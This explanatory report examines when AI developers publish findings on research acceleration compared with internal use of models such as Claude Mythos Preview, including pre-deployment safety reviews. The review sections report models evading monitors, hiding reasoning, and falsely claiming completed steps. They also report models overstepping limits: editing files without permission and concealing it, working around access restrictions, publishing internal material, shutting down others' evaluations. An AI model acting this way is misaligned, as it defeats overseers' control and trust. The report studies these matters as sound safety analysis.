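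Later evidence casts some doubt on the April explanation but doesn't refute it. METR studied Anthropic again that autumn and estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The period since October 2025 includes the final months of work on Mythos Preview, but also more than seven months in which staff used it and its successors. People could therefore have produced the first gains and AI many of the later ones. Outsiders can't easily separate the two, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

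### Evidence that cannot exist before staff use a model

Some of the evidence behind the April finding could have existed on 23 February, the day before internal use began, but the most important evidence could not have.

| Evidence | Result for Mythos Preview | Possible before internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research tasks | Passed nearly all, so they ruled nothing out | Yes |
| Outside tester's research problem | Four of five insights | Yes |
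| Slope-ratio test | 1.86 to 4.3 | Yes |
| Interviews about the cause of the gains | Human research | Yes |
| Survey on replacing an entry-level researcher | One of 18 said already; four gave even odds | No |
| Survey on productivity | About fourfold | No |
| Follow-up of claimed breakthroughs | Real but smaller than first thought | No |
| Examples of failures in real work | Errors that users had to catch | No |
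| Daily use, the main reason | Not close to replacing researchers | No |

With only the first four rows, Anthropic would have known that the model did very well on research tasks and that human work had sped up progress. It would have had little basis for predicting what the model would do for its researchers, so a cautious company could not have ruled out the threshold.

Harder tests might help, but they are difficult to produce quickly enough. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, before its release in June, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and a little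 extra information from Anthropic.

By September, METR was using more of Anthropic's own data. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers about the model's capabilities and an interview with one of the Anthropic staff who track AI research ability. It also had 10 business days to test the model itself. A developer could gather most of this without using the model in ordinary research, but its staff can answer questions about the model's practical value much better once colleagues have worked with it.

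For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) separated two questions that a single finding tends to combine: whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model, and whether using the model would do so now. A developer can answer the first question before anyone uses the new model, because the answer depends on earlier models. Answering the second requires either a forecast or experience with the new model.

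A controlled trial could supply some of that experience early. Anthropic already runs such trials in biology. To test Mythos Preview, it gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, some with the model and others with only the internet, and compared the results. A similar trial with AI researchers would measure the model's effect rather than rely on people's guesses, and at most a few dozen people would need access. But 16 hours is too short to reveal the weakness that staff listed first, which was difficulty managing an ambiguous task for a week. The breakthroughs that later looked smaller also suggest that people overrate a new model at first, so a short pilot based on opinions could mislead.

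METR suggested tracking figures that might change earlier, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs. Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, which proposes publishing, among other things, how much AI research is done by AI. A company could collect such figures continuously, without waiting for a new model, but they describe the effect of models already in use.

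Earlier evidence from trends, outside tests and a short trial could therefore support a provisional finding before internal use, but it could not have given Anthropic the grounds it relied on in April. As models pass more of the formal tests, the finding depends more on experience using them, and waiting for that experience has greater drawbacks.

### The dispute over the February Risk Report

Anthropic's first Risk Report and version 3.0 of its policy date from 24 February, the day staff got access to Mythos Preview. Readers of the system card noticed the shared date and asked whether the Risk Report should have covered the model.

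Anthropic's new policy already covered internal models only if the company had determined that they could pose significant extra risk. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic promised to consider all its models, "including those we run only internally". The report named Opus 4.6 as the most capable, and its appendix of models stated that among the internal ones, "none currently have capabilities beyond that of Claude Opus 4.6". The conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low depended on the limits of Opus 4.6.

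There is a strong case that the Risk Report should have covered Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities, which worried the company enough that it reviewed the model's alignment before wide internal use, something it had never done before. Anthropic therefore had reason to think the model exceeded Opus 4.6 by the time that review started, at least a day before staff got access. Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic knew about Mythos when it issued the new policy. A reader of the Risk Report would have concluded that Anthropic was using nothing stronger than Opus 4.6 internally, which was true for a matter of hours at most.

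On the other side, the rule as worded did not cover a model without that determination, however strong its capabilities, and the review before internal use had gone well. The company later wrote that when it first deployed early versions internally, it was "not aware of the level of risk" they posed. Some of them took reckless actions, such as working around restrictions on their access, only once they were in use. The appendix may also have been accurate when staff wrote it. Anthropic has given only a date for the start of internal use, so the report could have come out first.

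But that admission about unknown risk concerns misaligned behaviour, and it is a weaker defence on automated research, where the early signs of capability were themselves the evidence of risk. Anthropic could reply that it had not yet made a finding, and that when it did, in April, it still considered the risk low. It does not appear to have publicly answered the question about the February report.

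Anthropic's position is defensible under the wording of the rule, because the company controlled when it made the determination that would have brought the model into scope. But the critics have the better argument about the rule's purpose. Although nothing suggests that including Mythos Preview would have changed the conclusion about automated research, one sentence about a stronger model entering internal use would have corrected readers' understanding 42 days sooner.

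The omission also affected outside scrutiny. METR began its official review of the Risk Report's section on automated research on 6 March, when Mythos Preview had been in internal use for 10 days. It published the review on 8 May, noting that neither the report nor the review applied to Mythos Preview. By then, more than two months had passed since Anthropic's staff began replacing the model that the review covered.

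Anthropic's later documents address the problem more explicitly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new sections on the dates a report covers, unreleased models, and review before internal deployment. Under the 30-day allowance in version 3.4 of the policy, a model that entered internal use on the day a report was published would now clearly fall outside that report. This removes the ambiguity, but the public would not have learned about Mythos Preview any sooner under the new rule.

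### Findings on later models

Later findings in 2026 seem to have followed the same order, though few include the date the lab started using the model. The February Risk Report noted that Anthropic gave Opus 4.6, like its other frontier models, to its own staff before its customers. For two of the models in the table below, that general practice is the only evidence for the order.

| Model | Start of internal use | Finding published | Published finding on AI research |
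|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April | Below the threshold, with less confidence than before |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By 15 July | 14 August | Risk from automated research low |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Probably before release | 1 September | Well below human researchers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Probably before release | 22 September | No sustained doubling caused by AI |
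| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Before release | November | Meets OpenAI's High level |

The clearest parallel is Model 2, which Anthropic built for internal use and described in its August Risk Report, which covered the situation as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding and agentic work. The public therefore learned of the model at least 30 days after it entered use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress.

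Anthropic's confidence fell further over the summer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, observed that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, because models had reached the top of its best tests. In the 1 September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's ability to accelerate internal research was "in line with current trends", which leaves open whether the trend itself had become steeper.

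METR later questioned the summer finding. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by that date. The review came out nearly four months after that date, and by then Anthropic had released at least two more models.

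Anthropic also expressed less certainty about the August finding in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. With an estimate this close to two, "below two" and "about two" could both be accurate but give the public different impressions.

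As with Mythos Preview, OpenAI's researchers were using GPT-6.2 Astra before the company made its finding that the model was at the High level. Without a starting date, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how long they had been using it. Outsiders can, however, assess internal use before a model is released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of misaligned behaviour by AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. That period includes the first three weeks in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview.

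## What developers check before staff use a new model

Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company published a finding on the model's research ability. Anthropic first kept the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team looked for signs that it might act against the company. This tested whether the model was safe to run inside Anthropic, not whether it would speed up the company's research. Developers have disclosed much less about how they examine that second question before staff get access.

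### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as capability and safety tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could therefore run early snapshots in coding tools such as Claude Code, including in "auto mode", in which software approves many of the model's actions for the user. Anthropic changed this practice to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its systems.

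Anthropic gave the first usable version only to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) then ran about a dozen short assessments at the same time. In some, they put the model in simulated situations to see how it behaved, then repeated this while suppressing internal signs that the model recognised a test. In others, they measured abilities that would help a model escape supervision, such as reasoning without writing the reasoning down. They also checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights. Finally, the team ran the new model on a week's worth of prompts that staff had given to coding agents and monitored what it did.

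The team combined its results into a single recommendation to go ahead, which Anthropic's research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. The team had found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. The model had also refused to help steal weights or important cryptographic keys, even under pressure.

Some results were less reassuring. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make bad intentions harder to spot. At times it claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for difficult maths problems. Anthropic thought the model's competence made such behaviour harder to see in a transcript, but that reviewers could still detect it.

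### What a day of testing missed

Once staff had the model, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. A researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation, and it shut down other people's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. A third found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that the review had caught none of the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, in monitored use.

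Anthropic identified several limits to its testing. Its automated auditor, a model that plays the part of a user, struggles to simulate very long sessions, which worried the company most. Restricting access to a small group limited the danger but also gave the model less varied work than the whole staff would have. The deadline encouraged the team to focus on obvious failures. In hindsight, Anthropic also thought it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot of the model to find technical problems.

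During internal testing, Anthropic saw early versions hide disallowed actions in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, which is rare enough that a short review would probably have missed the behaviour. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one case in n interactions would be 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n. That is about 10% for 10,000 interactions, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000. Anthropic's entire alignment assessment, which continued throughout post-training, produced tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that someone recognises the behaviour. Extending the review to a week would allow roughly seven times as many tests, but they would still not resemble long sessions well.

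In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. This is another reason to doubt that more tests of the same kind would have settled the matter. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that results mean less if models can tell when they are being tested. They still consider testing before deployment necessary but want developers to rely more on widening access in stages, monitoring models live and renewing permission to use them.

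Anthropic considered the review worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside real agent tools. The contents list of its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 has no section on such a review, while its August Risk Report has one on review before internal deployment. Anthropic therefore seems to have kept the practice in some form, but this evidence does not show whether every later model was reviewed, or for how long.

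A rule about "new models" has to specify which models count, because a company has many more models than it releases. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, including Model 2. The rule also has to specify when a new snapshot needs its own review. Anthropic reviewed the first version of Mythos Preview that staff could use, then adjusted the training several times in response to incidents, so staff later worked with versions that did not exist at the time of the review.

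### What other developers report

OpenAI's policy requires automated tests before it deploys a significant new agent, even one meant only for its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that some staff using a model trained for long-running tasks encountered failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, gave users more control and started monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

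Judging actions one at a time had been part of the problem. OpenAI explained that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved, and that a model working for long periods can learn what an approval system misses. It concluded that tests are most useful when they match the kind and length of real tasks. Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion three months earlier, which suggests that the weakness comes from the available methods and not only from one company's haste.

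Neither of these accounts concerns research acceleration, but OpenAI does report on it in its system cards. In the card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models, OpenAI stated that none of them reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. It described the card as an account of its safety work "before deployment", but that deployment was a worldwide launch, so the finding could have come before or after OpenAI's own researchers started using the models.

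Google DeepMind's October finding on Gemini 4 Argon is a reported result rather than just a policy, but it also does not establish what Google had checked when its engineers first got the model.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from advanced technology, surveyed OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Z.ai about whether outside safety tests had finished before broad internal use. One company said they had, and another said they had finished afterwards. A third said that outsiders had completed all their tests on situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks beforehand, but not necessarily their other tests.

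The answers about required testing differed just as much. One company had no formal requirements for managing the risks of internal use, and another required the same effort as for external release. OpenAI answered in its own words that models at its Critical level, or forecast to reach it, would need extra safeguards during development whether or not it released them, and that it had no such model at the time. That answer covers extremely capable models, but not how much testing OpenAI required before its staff could widely use an ordinary new one.

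The Institute also asked about safeguards. Two companies said they gave helpful-only versions only to staff with a legitimate research need. One of them also logged all internal inputs and outputs and kept them for at least 30 days. None of the companies chose the options of analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity or monitoring suspicious outputs live.

These are companies' descriptions of their own rules, and some are out of date. OpenAI has since had a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI also began in August 2026 to require monitoring whenever its Astra model used tools, a requirement that had previously applied only to training and evaluation.

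The survey's wording also limits what can be learned from it about research acceleration. The option for companies that had completed only some outside tests before internal use named situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks, but not AI research. The same was true of the option for companies with equally strict internal and external rules. A developer could truthfully choose either option even if no one had tested whether its model would speed up research.

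Testing a model before staff use it carries risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and network access after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of post-training. Anthropic has also strengthened the environments in which it trains and tests models. Longer testing before internal use reduces the risk from staff's work with the model, but the testing is safe only if the test environment is secure.

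### Safety checks and acceleration checks

A developer needs different evidence to assess the risk that a model is unsafe and the risk that it accelerates AI research, because a model that follows every instruction faithfully could still double the pace of research, and a deceitful, destructive one could be too weak a researcher to speed it up. For safety, the developer needs to know what the model does against its users' wishes, and for acceleration, how much good research work it does when they ask.

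Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, yet thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because staff gave it harder tasks and supervised it less closely. Delegating in this way also saves researchers time, so a reassuring safety review may speed up research by encouraging staff to hand over more work.

| Check | Evidence on safety inside the company | Evidence on research acceleration |
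|---|---|---|
| Simulated situations and attempts to provoke theft | Direct, but weak for long tasks | Almost none |
| Tests for deliberate underperformance | Direct | Indirect: they help show whether capability scores are reliable |
| Replaying a week of staff prompts | Direct | Possible, if the developer also grades the quality of the work |
| Automated research tasks | Little | Useful mainly when a model fails them |
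| Trend in general capability | Little | Shows whether progress has already sped up, but not why |
| Monitored internal use | Direct | Direct, but only once staff use the model for research |

The replayed prompts came closer to measuring research value than any other assessment in the 24-hour review. Anthropic used them to look for misbehaviour, but it could also have graded the new model's work for quality and compared it with the previous model's work on the same prompts.

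For its Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic later did something similar with 886 real, everyday uses of a nearly final version, using Claude to find and group the mistakes. In 41 cases Mythos 5 stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it was not, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. Anthropic also had a model score internal coding sessions for the value and impact of the work.

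Applying that scoring to replayed prompts would give a developer a rough comparison between the old and new models before staff had access to the new one. The comparison would probably underrate a much better model, because people choose tasks that suit the model they have, and the prompts would come from work with the old one. A replay also can't show how a user would have responded to a different answer, so it becomes less realistic as a session goes on. Even so, it would provide an early measurement of the new model's usefulness for the developer's own work, and Anthropic has already shown that the exercise can fit into a day.

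The other early evidence has become less informative. Mythos 5 passed all but one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and it scored 85.3% on the remaining one, close to the 90% threshold. Anthropic also found that scores for speeding up a language model's training had depended partly on which processor a run used. Correcting this raised the published scores of several models by more than 40%. Such errors can take months to find, so a developer should be cautious about a finding that depends on one day's scores.

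The trend in general capability was more useful. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 158.9 for the best snapshot of Mythos Preview. Both models were above the older trend line by a similar amount. If AI had started a feedback loop, Anthropic would have expected Mythos 5 to be further above the line. The company could have calculated this without giving the model to its researchers. However, like the slope ratio for Mythos Preview, it reflects only help from earlier models.

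Anthropic still said extensive daily use was the most significant reason for its finding. It also relied on unpublished internal measures, which indicated that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement and had not doubled the overall pace. Anthropic already depended on staff before the 24-hour review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's finding on Opus 4.6 had depended mainly on its staff survey.

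### Monitored use as a substitute for an early finding

Developers have good reason to learn from internal use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the Mythos Preview system card, treats monitored pilot use as a key source of evidence because a model that behaves well only in tests can't distort evidence from real work. But ordinary work may not include the strange or extreme situations that testers can create, so Anthropic uses both pilot use and tests.

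One of Anthropic's experiments supports this combination. The company trained a model to start putting bugs into code once it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit failed to detect the model, although audits had succeeded in earlier exercises, but its monitoring system did detect the harmful behaviour. OpenAI similarly said its long-running model had reinforced the value of learning through gradual deployment. Mowshowitz, who disputes much of Anthropic's August Risk Report, agrees that pilot use is valuable if the company monitors it properly.

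The same argument seems to apply to acceleration. Since Anthropic's findings depend mainly on daily use, a formal finding before anyone used the model might be little better than a guess. Developers also test models throughout training, so they would have some warning of an extraordinary jump, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

For safety, this case is convincing if access grows gradually and the monitoring works, but neither is certain. Anthropic moved Mythos Preview from a small testing group to widespread internal use after one day. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Some harm is also irreversible. If a model posts internal material publicly, the company can delete it but can't be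 sure that nobody has copied it.

The case for relying on monitoring during internal use is weaker when the concern is that a model will accelerate AI research, even if the monitoring is perfect. Systems that search for theft, deception and sabotage are not designed to measure how much a model contributes to a research project. A developer could measure that contribution separately, but if it waits for evidence from ordinary internal use, the research that the finding is supposed to inform will already have started.

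Pausing access does not undo research already done with a model. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI had already used the paused model in work that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The pause prevented further incidents, but the result remained. A better training method found with a model's help would also remain after a pause.

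A pilot would be a better substitute if the developer limited both the number of users and the kind of work. Staff could use the model for safety research, security and ordinary engineering while capabilities research waited, as in the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November 2026. The developer would learn less about capabilities research than by using the model for it. But safety researchers also write code, run experiments and interpret confusing results, so the developer could learn a good deal from their work about how much the model would speed up other staff.

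## How research can speed up before a finding is published

Any help that a new model gives AI researchers begins the day they get it. Critics of findings published at a model's release argue that developers use their best models for research before releasing them, and that this brings the next model sooner. They conclude that part of the speed-up has already happened when a finding about the first model appears.

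### The critics' argument

Few people dispute that developers do research with unreleased models. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the system card came out, and OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. People disagree about how much this use speeds up development of the next model. If there is any speedup, it can begin before the developer publishes its finding about the current model's AI research capability, unless the developer publishes that finding before its staff start using the model for research.

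METR made the general case for earlier testing in January 2025. It said an unreleased model can harm the public if thieves steal its weights, employees misuse it, or it pursues goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging further AI research. A test just before release can't prevent harm that internal use has already caused, so METR asked developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast the abilities of future models and avoid building any that their safeguards couldn't handle.

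METR wanted developers to publish how they decide whether to build larger models and how they reduce the risks of internal use, and it wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers. It did not ask developers to announce every new ability immediately. METR thought they could treat AI capabilities similarly to software security flaws, which people can disclose responsibly without publishing them right away.

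METR's post was mostly about theft, misuse and loss of control. Research speed is more prominent in Apollo Research's report on internal deployment, published later in 2025. In it, Stix and colleagues reasoned that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at an AI company, so the first company to automate their work could keep extending its lead. That company would also have a reason to withhold its best models from customers, because they include its competitors. Stix and colleagues warned that a company might unknowingly hand its research to a model that was secretly pursuing other goals, or gain great power before anyone outside noticed.

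Stix and colleagues proposed that developers write a system card before deploying a model internally and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. They also proposed a board to oversee decisions about internal use, and limits on which employees could use the most advanced systems. They acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how companies used their models internally, so in 2025 the argument rested more on incentives than on measurements of faster research.

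Two delays need different remedies. The first runs from the start of internal use to the finding. The developer has not yet formally judged the model, so earlier testing would help. The second runs from the finding to its publication. The developer knows its conclusion but the public does not, so a disclosure deadline would help. Apollo's proposed card would shorten the first delay and inform governments during the second, but the public might still have to wait for the finding.

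### How much progress fits into the gap

Suppose that research runs at *s* times the pace it would have without AI, and that *g* days pass between the start of internal use and publication. The extra progress is

(*s* − 1) × *g*,

measured in days of research at the no-AI pace. For a model that doubles the pace and a gap of 42 days, as with Mythos Preview, the result is (2 − 1) × 42 = 42 days. The developer has done 84 days' worth of research in 42 days.

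That figure includes help that staff would have had from the previous model anyway. If the previous model already made research 1.5 times as fast, it would have added 21 days of progress over the same period, so the developer gains only the other 21 by giving researchers the new model before publication. The full figure measures how far AI as a whole has moved the research forward.

The next model would arrive 10.5 calendar days sooner, not 21. The 21 days are days of work at the no-AI pace, and a company working at double speed does that work in half the time.

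Anthropic's April estimates imply a smaller effect for Mythos Preview. If the overall pace was roughly 1.3 times the pace without AI, as estimated, the 42-day gap allowed about 13 days of extra progress, and less after subtracting the speedup already available from Claude Opus 4.6.

Gains compound when each model helps to build the next. Suppose each generation would take 180 days to develop without AI, and each new model, starting with the first, makes research 1.25 times as fast as before. The developer publishes its finding about each model 42 days after internal use starts.

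| Model in use | Pace compared with no AI | Days to build the next model | Share of that work done within 42 days | Extra progress in 42 days compared with using the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.25 | 144 | 29% | 10.5 days |
| Second | 1.56 | 115 | 36% | 13.1 days |
| Third | 1.95 | 92 | 46% | 16.4 days |
| Fourth | 2.44 | 74 | 57% | 20.5 days |

The delay stays at 42 days, but it takes up a growing share of the time between models. The developer would have used the fourth model to finish more than half the work on the fifth before the public read anything about the fourth.

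The example assumes that every generation takes the same amount of work, but ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If each generation took 25% more work than the last, the extra work would exactly cancel the gain in speed. Every generation would then take 144 days, and 42 days would still be 29% of each one. The example also assumes that the developer has enough computing power to test all the extra ideas and that researchers get the full benefit on the first day. Researchers need time to learn what a new model can do, so they probably make less progress during a short gap than the formula implies.

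### How well the argument holds up

A developer can answer that a correct negative finding limits what the public missed. If the threshold is a doubling and the model has not crossed it, then *s* is below 2, and the public missed less than 42 days of extra progress during a 42-day gap. On this view, the delay is harmful mainly when a model crosses the threshold.

That limit depends on what the threshold measures. If progress without AI has slowed to half its best historical rate, for example, AI would have to make research four times as fast to cross Anthropic's current threshold. In 42 days, a model just below that threshold could add almost 126 extra days of progress at the slower rate, equal to almost 63 days at the best historical rate. OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level is a fivefold speed-up over 2024. A model just short of that could add almost 168 extra days of progress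 at the 2024 pace in the same period.

Critics can also reply that negative findings may be wrong. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Nobody knows in advance which model will cross a threshold, so a developer can't limit early testing to the models that will. These are persuasive reasons to check every frontier model before using it for research, but they don't show that the unreported progress has been large in most cases.

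The available measures may not detect a crossing until long after internal use starts, which is a more awkward problem for the critics. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user puts the recent trend on Anthropic's general capability index at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, as METR estimates, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. Over 42 days, the faster trend adds only about 1.6 points more than the slower one. dprkay found a gap of about that size between internal Anthropic models and public ones with the same dates, and these may be different checkpoints of one underlying model. Six weeks is therefore too short to reliably tell a doubling of the pace from ordinary variation.

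Better tests might detect a speedup in research sooner, but they are becoming harder to build. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. If a developer had to make its finding before internal use, it might report that it saw no change in the trend.

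Part of the delay in detection, however, comes from late disclosure. Mowshowitz noted that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that this explanation fails once internal models are included. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom he quotes, made the same point about AI companies generally. Outsiders who see only released models will notice a change in the trend late, even if the developer can already see it in its own data.

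For example, on 16 August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). On 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the most aggressive forecaster had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They attributed the change to METR's estimates, which drew on data that Anthropic had kept private.

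Anthropic's threshold also covers expected acceleration, so a developer could use the forecasts that METR asked for in 2025 to support a finding before a trend changes.

Limits on computing power offer developers a different defence. Because of those limits, Anthropic estimated in April that doubling its progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain in productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a much lower requirement in three steps:

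1. Progress in AI capabilities comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If the growth in training compute stays the same, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. New algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the work done, so the gain in researchers' output has to be two to three times squared, or about four- to ninefold.
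3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so researchers need further help just to keep up the new pace. After several months, the necessary gain might be about tenfold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic study, notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold in their own productivity. On her assumptions, that is enough to double the pace of progress. Under the relationship between productivity and progress used in Anthropic's April estimate, the same gain would multiply the pace by only about 1.6. The results differ because the two calculations use different assumptions about how much limited computing power holds research back.

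Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI has already roughly doubled the pace of research by adding research labour, so a shortage of computing power has not blocked all gains from added labour. He still thinks the shortage could slow progress later, especially if many new algorithms only work at larger scales of training. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how strong that conclusion is.

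Critics can show that a finding comes late even if *s* is only 1.3, because that pace still adds about 13 days of progress in a 42-day gap. But limited computing power weakens the claim that a major change goes unseen in each gap, and it would also slow the growth in the compounding example.

### What developers had published when the signs appeared

The table gives the dates of four signs of acceleration and what each developer had formally concluded by the time each sign became public.

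| Sign | When it began | When it became public | Developer's published finding around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster gains on Anthropic's capability index | October 2025, by METR's later estimate | April 2026 | Below the threshold, with gains due to human research |
| More code from each Anthropic engineer | 2025, then faster in 2026 | By July 2026 | August: AI research risk low |
| Drastically faster AI progress, according to Anthropic's chief executive | Around summer 2026 | September 2026 | No sustained doubling caused by AI |
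| Faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level |

Anthropic disclosed the faster pace in its April system card for Mythos Preview, which included the slope ratios. The disagreement was over what caused them. Anthropic later reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

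In a METR research note of 8 July, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of individual Anthropic researchers. Overall progress could still have sped up by much less than a factor of two.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged in its Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but believed it was not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Readers of the Risk Report therefore knew that a speed-up was under way, but not how close the company's private estimate was to the threshold.

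The following month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. This trend and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had convinced him that companies needed to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

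Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, before an attempt to coordinate globally. Evaluators inside a company could learn about a speed-up as it happened, though the public would still depend on what the company let the evaluators publish.

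Amodei's statement about the speed-up is significant because he can see Anthropic's private data, but he gave no figure for the acceleration or for AI's part in it. His statement also sounds much more dramatic than Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two can both be true, because an acceleration that began in the summer had lasted only a few months by September, and progress can be drastically faster without being twice as fast. But someone who read only the system card would have had little idea that the chief executive considered the change serious enough to justify slowing the industry down.

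*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) uses the documents for Anthropic's share offering to trace a change in the company's formal position in early November. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. On 9 November, it reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic disclosed in a second amendment that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

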